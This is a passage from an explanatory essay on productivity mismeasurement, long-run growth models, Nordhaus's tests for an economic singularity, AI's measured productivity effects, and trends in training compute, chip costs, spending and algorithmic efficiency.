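Some economists doubt that the slowdown was real. A free search engine adds only its advertising revenue to national output, however useful it is. If this year's phone is twice as good as last year's at the same price, a price index that ignores quality misses the improvement. Coyle and Hampton quote David Byrne's estimate that about half of American investment in electronic equipment, and 60 percent of consumption of it, is measured using price indexes with little or no research showing that they can separate changes in quality from inflation.

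Estimates of the missing output are fairly modest. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured what Facebook was worth to people by offering them money to give it up for a month. They estimated in *GDP-B* (2019) that counting this value would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Chad Syverson calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that the slowdown had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. The largest published estimate of the value of internet services covered only about a third of that. He also found that the slowdown was no worse in countries that used more IT.

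Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when growth slowed. Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found the opposite in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). Their corrections to IT prices raise growth more before 2004 than after, partly because American factories made more of the hardware in the earlier years.

Unrecorded investment may be a larger problem. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and rewriting its procedures around new software is investing, but national accounts treat most of this spending as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are adapting and too high later, when they benefit. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for such investment around computers and software would put the level of American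 TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. That gap accumulated over decades, and the estimate relies on stock-market values to infer the missing investment.

### Hanson's growth modes

A decade of faster growth is a small change compared with those that came with farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for changes on that scale in 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The estimates for the period before modern times rely mostly on population figures. He models history as a few "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. A faster mode starts small and eventually outgrows the slower one.

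He fitted two versions. The first simply adds the modes together. The second, which he prefers, replaces the sum with

combined output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are the output of the old and new modes. A large a makes the changeover sudden and a small one makes it gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
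| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Neither version has a mode that begins in the 1940s. In the simple sum, the 15-year mode takes over in 1903. In the preferred version, the industrial mode has been growing for centuries and overtakes the old one only in 2020. By this test, computing was part of the industrial mode, although a series with so few points could easily fail to show a change that had just begun.

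Hanson then asks what would happen if another transition resembled the earlier ones. In the preferred version of his model, each growth mode doubled output 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the current doubling time of 6.3 years shrank by the same factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that the economy will start doubling every month or faster, probably within a century or so, and expects the change to take less than five years.

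The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleadingly narrow, because it comes from only three earlier accelerations, one of them the change from growth in animal brains to growth in human populations. With the simple sum, the same method gives anything from under three weeks to four years. The preferred version also implied that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

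Its prediction for the industrial mode has not been accurate either. At the changeover, the growth rate should be the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5 percent in 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has studied long-run growth, notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.6 percent a year.

Other researchers read the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster. Recent decades also fit this reading poorly. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output. The one that ended in 1960 took 20 years, the next took 15, and the one that ended in 1995 took 20 again. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. World output therefore grew fastest when computers were rare and more slowly as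 they spread. Slower population growth explains part of this, because these figures measure total output, not output per person.

### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

Growth accounting also suggests that computing could change the growth rate permanently only if computers' share of income held steady or rose as they became cheaper. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) examines whether this is happening. He defines a singularity as growth that accelerates without limit.

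In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. This is the percentage by which firms raise their use of computing relative to labour when the relative price of computing falls by 1 percent.

- If the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of income as it gets cheaper, and further improvement eventually makes no difference to growth.
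- If it is exactly 1, the share stays constant and growth is steady.
- If it is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent. The economy then consists almost entirely of computers that help produce more computers, and growth keeps accelerating.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, computing that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth changes little for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise explosively, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

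An earlier version of the article, Nordhaus (2017), describes six tests on American data. It counts the singularity as having arrived when the economy grows by 20 percent a year.

| Prediction | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
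| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising, though computers' own share recently fell | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Productivity surges in industries that use IT | No broad increase through 2014 | Negative |

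The last test checks for mismeasurement. If computers had improved much more than the statistics show, the industries that buy them would show unexplained gains. The published article changed the list of tests somewhat, adding tests of wages and the price of capital, but also concluded that a singularity is not near.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with fast-falling prices. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the share of spending on such goods fell slightly, which slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percent a year.

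These tests are good evidence that computing had not changed the growth rate by about 2014, but much weaker evidence about the future. The 100-year estimates extend recent trends in a straight line, while in Nordhaus's own simulation the change is slow at first and then very fast. The elasticity could also change. In Nordhaus's example of an airliner's crew, cutting the pilots from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting them from one to none removes labour from the calculation. Past data come almost entirely from computers that still needed someone to work with them.

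### AI and productivity in 2025 and 2026

AI has revived the question, but recent productivity figures are hard to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the full year to that quarter, it grew by only 1.9 percent. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged about 2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. This acceleration is smaller than the one in the 1990s, and much of it came before many firms used AI.

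AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. This does not mean that growth would have almost stopped without AI. The category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment was imported, which does not count towards American output. Without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have encouraged other investment. Building a data centre also raises output during construction, whether or not the finished centre makes anyone more productive.

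Studies of particular jobs have found larger productivity gains than those in the national figures. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour. But customer-service representatives are only about 2 percent of American workers. If all of them gained as much, the whole economy would see a one-time rise of about 0.3 percent in output per worker.

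Not every job benefits this much. In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools made programmers faster, but METR considered the result unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, and the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

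Firms report the same gap between use and results. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu used such evidence to make a forecast with a version of the growth-accounting rule, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. He estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks and would save about 14 percent on each. The product is a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel,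 in *AI and Growth* (2024), used the same method but read the evidence more optimistically. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, about what Oliner and Sichel found for IT in 1974–90.

The two forecasts differ tenfold because researchers disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each. Both forecasts are based on experiments with early chatbots, so AI systems that can do more kinds of work would raise the estimates. The calculation also includes only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any effect AI might have on the pace of research.

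## Does AI's recent growth in compute continue the long trend?

Since 2010, the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of four or five each year. By Nordhaus's figures, the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.57 a year from 1945 to 2006. Cheaper computing can therefore explain only part of the growth in training compute. How large a part depends on whether computing kept getting cheaper after 2006.

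### Processors after 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022. They matched processors' scores on the SPEC benchmarks, which Nordhaus had also used, with the chips' prices at release, and fitted a line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. On average, computing per dollar grew by about 57 percent a year in 2000–2005, 23 percent in 2005–2015 and 3 percent in 2015–2022. They report these as annual falls in cost of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 percent, measured in base-10 logarithms.

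The table shows their converted rates beside Nordhaus's natural logarithmic rate of 60.8 percent for the years after 1995. It also includes two kinds of specialised chip.

| What a dollar buys | Period | Base-10 rate | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 1995–2006 | 0.264 | 1.84 | 1.1 years |
| Processors | 2000–2005 | 0.195 | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| Processors | 2005–2015 | 0.090 | 1.23 | 3.3 years |
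| Processors | 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 1.03 | 21 years |
| Graphics chips | 2006–2015 | 0.142 | 1.39 | 2.1 years |
| Graphics chips | 2015–2022 | 0.081 | 1.21 | 3.7 years |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 0.173 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |

Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced only the processor, so the difference between 1.84 and 1.57 may reflect the method. The slowdown within Coyle and Hampton's own series is harder to attribute to method. It began about when Dennard scaling ended and designers could no longer raise clock rates without overheating the chip. They began putting several processors, or "cores", on each chip instead. Extra cores help a machine finish many separate tasks but do little for a single task that cannot be divided. In the benchmarks, performance on single tasks grew more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks completed per hour kept growing at nearly the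 old pace until about 2015.

The figure of 1.4 percent probably understates how fast the cost of computing fell in the most recent years. It averages four tests, and on one of them, single tasks with decimal numbers, the cost rose by about 15 percent a year. Without that test, the average decline is 3.9 percent, a factor of 1.09 a year, which is still far slower than any rate in Nordhaus's series after 1945.

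### How much weight to give graphics chips

Many buyers had meanwhile moved their heaviest work to graphics chips (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. Coyle and Hampton find that the price of computing on these chips also fell more slowly after 2015, but still by a factor of 1.21 a year. An index of all computing must combine the two kinds of chip, and nobody has good figures for how much work each does. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. In two, graphics chips did 1 percent of the work in 2006 and their share then grew by 10 or 30 percent a year. The third uses graphics chips' share of computing power on the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

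| Share of graphics chips by 2022 | Factor per year, 2005–2015 | Factor per year, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (share grows 10% a year) | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 45% (share on the TOP500 list) | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 50% (share grows 30% a year) | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Progress almost stopped after 2015 with a 5 percent share but hardly slowed with a 50 percent share. In the 50 percent case, the combined index improves slightly faster than either kind of chip. That could not happen with fixed shares, so part of the improvement must come from the assumed move of work from processors to graphics chips.

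The right weight depends on the user. A bank that runs accounting software gains little from graphics chips, while an AI laboratory does nearly all its training on them or on similar chips. But even the most favourable assumption gives growth by a factor of 1.21 a year, well below the average of 1.57 since 1945. The long trend in general-purpose computing slowed after 2005, and the choice of weights affects only whether there appears to be a second slowdown ten years later.

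### AI chips and coarser arithmetic

Performance per dollar has since grown faster for chips sold for AI. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Twelve quarters is a short period, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the average. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years.

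This rate is close to the post-war average, but it measures a different kind of computing, because much of a GB300's performance is available only for multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers.

AI chips have become much faster partly by using lower-precision numbers. Across 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, Epoch AI found that 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats, run on circuits built for matrix multiplication, were on average about 8, 13 and 18 times as fast as the older 32-bit format on the same chip. Speed in the 32-bit format doubled every 2.3 years, so an 18-fold gain equals almost ten years of progress at that rate. Lower precision accounts for only part of the gain, since the special circuits also add speed.

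Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent partly corrects for the shift to lower-precision arithmetic, because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same in both formats. Estimates of training compute usually count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so some of their growth comes from lower precision. Designers can't keep halving the number of bits for long. They have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave one bit per number.

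Memory on the same chips has also lagged, with its capacity and the speed at which data moves in and out of it both doubling only about every four years. A chip that has to wait for data cannot reach its advertised speed, so speed in actual use has probably grown more slowly than advertised speed.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

Interest in training compute took off in 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis better known as "AI and Compute". Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the operations used to train 15 well-known systems. When a publication gave enough detail, they counted operations directly. For AlexNet, the count was:

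1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 operations each × 3 for training ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

Otherwise, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and assumed that a third of the chips' capacity did useful work. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within about 10 percent. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a series that spans a factor of 300,000.

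Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed this growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the systems it studied used between one and eight graphics chips.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end. Carey (2018), in a guest post for AI Impacts, replied that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable. A rough calculation supports him. The hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars. If each year compute grew tenfold and chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective, the cost of that hardware would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years. OpenAI estimated that the whole world spent $1 trillion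 a year on computer hardware.

The slowdown came much sooner. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 400-fold in the two and a half years between them. AlphaGo Zero was probably an exception, because DeepMind spent far more on it than other developers were spending at the time. As the last point in OpenAI's series, it made the trend line steeper.

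### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, about three times as many as anyone had before, and found three trends:

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 |
| Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| Very large systems, from late 2015 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 |

Until 2010, training compute grew about as fast as the price of computing fell, as one would expect if researchers' budgets had hardly changed. OpenAI found a similar trend when it later extended its own data back to 1959, and the booms and slumps in AI funding barely showed. Moravec had claimed that the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout the period from 1960 to 1990. His claim and the growth in training compute can both be right, because the growth was measured in milestone systems, which are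 not typical, and researchers may also have run those systems for longer.

The acceleration after 2010 is too large for most weaknesses in the data to explain. The early trend is estimated from only 19 systems over 58 years, but its 95 percent interval is a doubling every 17 to 29 months, much slower than the six-month doubling after 2010. The start date is less certain, because Sevilla and colleagues see no sudden jump and their results hardly change if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010.

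The third trend that Sevilla and colleagues describe is more doubtful. It begins with AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies started to train systems with about a hundred times as much compute as other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems in this trend by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. They are not confident that these systems form a separate trend. If they do, companies made a one-time jump in spending, and the compute used to train the largest systems then grew more slowly than the compute used for ordinary ones.

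Later data favour fast growth at the top as well. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, its estimate is fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a billion times as many as AlexNet took, which also works out at about fivefold a year. (Not every new flagship sets a record, and OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5.)

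### What makes up the difference

A developer can increase the compute for a training run by using faster chips, using more chips or running them longer. Epoch AI estimated the trend in each for leading models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
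| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 |

The three factors multiply to 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI finds for training compute as a whole. Developers do not disclose all three factors for every model, so each estimate comes from a somewhat different set of models. For the models with complete information, the combined trend is 4.27. Developers may also have learned to use their chips more fully, by perhaps 10 percent a year, but that figure comes from only 22 models.

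Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Faster chips account for log 1.41 / log 3.65, or just over a quarter. More chips account for about two-fifths and longer runs for a third.

A new chip is faster partly because it costs more, so faster chips are not quite the same as cheaper computing. Cost data separate cheaper computing from higher spending more cleanly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing therefore supplied a factor of 5 / 3.5, or about 1.43 a year, very close to Moore's two-year doubling and not far below Nordhaus's average. Over five years at these rates, cheaper computing would multiply training compute by about 6 and higher spending would multiply it by 525.

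The part of AI's compute growth that comes from cheaper computing continues the long trend at roughly the old pace. The much larger part comes from rising budgets, and no one could have predicted it from Nordhaus's or Kurzweil's series. Kurzweil did expect people to spend more on computing as it improved, but his formula fits the price of computing, not the size of the largest computing job.

### Clusters, money and power

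AI supercomputers show the same pattern. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Their cost had doubled every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. The data cover only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but probably include most of the largest machines. In June 2022 the most expensive AI supercomputer had cost $200 million. Three years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost more than $7 billion.

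The leading machines' power draw also doubled every 13 months. Performance per watt therefore doubled about every 2.4 years, close to the 2.6 years that Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000. The slowdown in energy efficiency gains has affected AI chips too, and developers have made up for it by using more electricity. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips had the combined performance of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

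Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales gives yearly totals in 2025 dollars, which can be combined with its figures for performance per dollar:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

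Nearly all the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, but in 2025 better chips contributed more than higher spending did. Much of that change came from one product generation, so it may not last, but it shows that the relative contributions of chips and spending can change quickly. More recent figures suggest slower growth than in either year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant.

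The leading laboratories are increasing their spending faster than the overall market. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These sums pay for experiments and serving customers as well as training.

### The research effort behind cheaper chips

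Even the steady fall in the price of computing has required more and more research spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, divides the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to estimate roughly how many researchers the money could hire. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year throughout (a natural logarithmic rate), but by 2014 this growth took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, fell by almost 7 percent a year.

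If the number of researchers had stopped growing, and productivity had kept falling at that rate, the growth rate of transistor counts would have halved about every ten years. This calculation treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Going from 20 billion transistors to 40 billion could reasonably count as a larger achievement than going from 2,000 to 4,000, and by that measure researchers have become far more productive. But a forecast of growth rates depends on the research effort needed for the next doubling, which has risen steeply.

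The finding also makes cheaper computing harder to separate from higher spending, because growing sales let chipmakers fund more research. If spending on AI chips levelled off, manufacturers would have less reason to pay for the next generation, and after some years chip prices would probably fall more slowly.

### How long can spending lead?

Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of compute growth to stop contributing. At 1.53-fold growth a year, a 100-day run would reach a full year in about three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a practical maximum. Better chips and methods arrive during a very long run, so a developer who starts one risks finishing behind a developer who started later. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall from more than fourfold a year to about 2.4-fold (1.41 × 1.69).

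To make up for this by adding chips faster, leading developers would have to take a growing share of the world's chips, and that share cannot grow indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that the computing power used for leading training runs already grows about as fast as the total stock of Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. They also need much of that compute to serve customers, whose demand for model output seems to be growing faster than the supply of chips.

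A single training run can't take a growing share of the world's computing capacity forever, but it is still some way from the limit. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and does useful work 40 percent of the time, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. That is nearly 400 times the number used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and world capacity 2.5-fold, the largest run would need about five years to reach a tenth of that capacity. Well before then, developers would have to use many sites at once or build far larger ones.

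The data centres now in operation are large enough to keep the trend going for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis belonging to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has the performance of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, and about what the largest training run would use at the end of 2026 if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

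Planned data centres point to slower growth ahead. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned centres, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies a doubling every ten or eleven months from now on. Companies may still announce others, but a gigawatt-scale centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open by early 2028 should already be under construction.

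Money may run short before chips or electricity do. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to build more. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current annual rate of about $40 billion, it would reach about $640 billion in two years.

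The usual reply is that revenue can grow too. The combined revenues of the leading AI companies rose more than ninefold in 2023–2024, and lenders will probably keep financing data centres as long as customers keep paying for what the centres produce. Growth in compute therefore depends on whether AI is useful enough to pay for itself, whereas Moore's law never depended on any one field doing so.

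The most detailed case for continued growth is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They examined electric power, chip production, training data and the delays caused by spreading a training run over very many chips. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times the compute of Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. For training runs to stay within that size until the end of 2030, their compute could grow by an average of only about threefold a year. Even this optimistic forecast therefore implies a slowdown from the present fivefold pace, though growth would still be twice as fast as that of computing per dollar in the fastest decades on record.

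Earlier forecasts of a slowdown are a reason for some caution about predicting when one will come. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the growth of training compute unsustainable, and that it might already be slowing. They had extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling time reported by OpenAI, and growth at that pace had indeed ended. But compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year for at least three more years, because companies raised their spending from millions of dollars to billions.

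## Can gains from algorithms be separated from gains from compute?

Comparing the 22,000-fold gain from better methods in 2012–2023 with the growth of compute assumes that a better method gives the same gain at every scale. If some methods work better with more compute, part of the gain comes from the two together, and the share credited to each depends on the counting method.

### The independence assumption

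In the usual model, a system's capability depends on its effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T:

capability = F(A × T)

Doubling efficiency then has the same effect as doubling compute, whatever the starting level of either. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so growth in effective compute splits neatly into a part for algorithms and a part for compute. Forecasts often rely on this. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write effective compute after t years as

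C₀ × (gᵢ × gₐ × gₕ)ᵗ

where C₀ is the starting level and the three factors are the yearly growth of the developer's investment in compute, of algorithms and data, and of hardware performance per dollar. No factor depends on the size of the others.

The method resembles growth accounting. The part credited to algorithms is a remainder, like total factor productivity, so it also includes unmeasured factors such as better data. Both methods assume that a new technique raises output by the same percentage at any scale. If a technique raised output only in large factories, an economist who ignored this would see productivity rise as factories grew, and might attribute the rise to a series of new inventions.

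The assumption also affects how researchers use scaling laws. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if A and T matter only through their product, an experiment that varies compute also measures the value of better algorithms. If they don't, it measures only the value of compute. Ho and colleagues could not test the assumption for their capability score because they had too little data on models spanning several orders of magnitude of compute.

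### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models, and it relates each word directly to the words before it.

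Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model and compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. The ratio between these amounts of compute is the compute-equivalent gain.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale signals before each layer | Rescale them after each layer | 1.87 |
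| Adapt the step size for each parameter (AdamW) | Use one step size for all (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Mark word order by rotation | Mark word order by fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains are small, and their combined effect is less than multiplying them would predict. Based on the separate results, undoing four of the changes made since 2017 should have raised the compute needed 3.55-fold, but the measured increase was only 1.33-fold. The researchers also included the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

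Removing algorithmic improvements from a model one at a time can exaggerate how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it.

Estimates from other studies add a factor of about 3 for better text, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brings the total to about 76-fold and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

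### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. To the best results at each level of compute, C, they fitted

loss − 1.9 = a × C^−α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-style components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

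The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the refinements since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so the Transformer's lead widens as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needs 29 times as much. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute.

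Another scale-dependent gain came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under Kaplan's rule, model size grew as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is compute, but the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate the gain from switching rules, and trained no new models for this part. The calculated gain is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

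They then extended both effects to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level they use for 2023:

| Change | Extrapolated gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data, as for Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

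The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate of 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenisation and many small innovations might explain the difference. They estimate that the total gain from algorithms at 10¹⁶ operations is only about 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law would bring in ten years.

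Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of these figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all the progress would have come from the Transformer.

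### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

All these totals depend on very small experiments, whose final runs took three days on eight older-generation graphics chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the scale dependence might change over that range.

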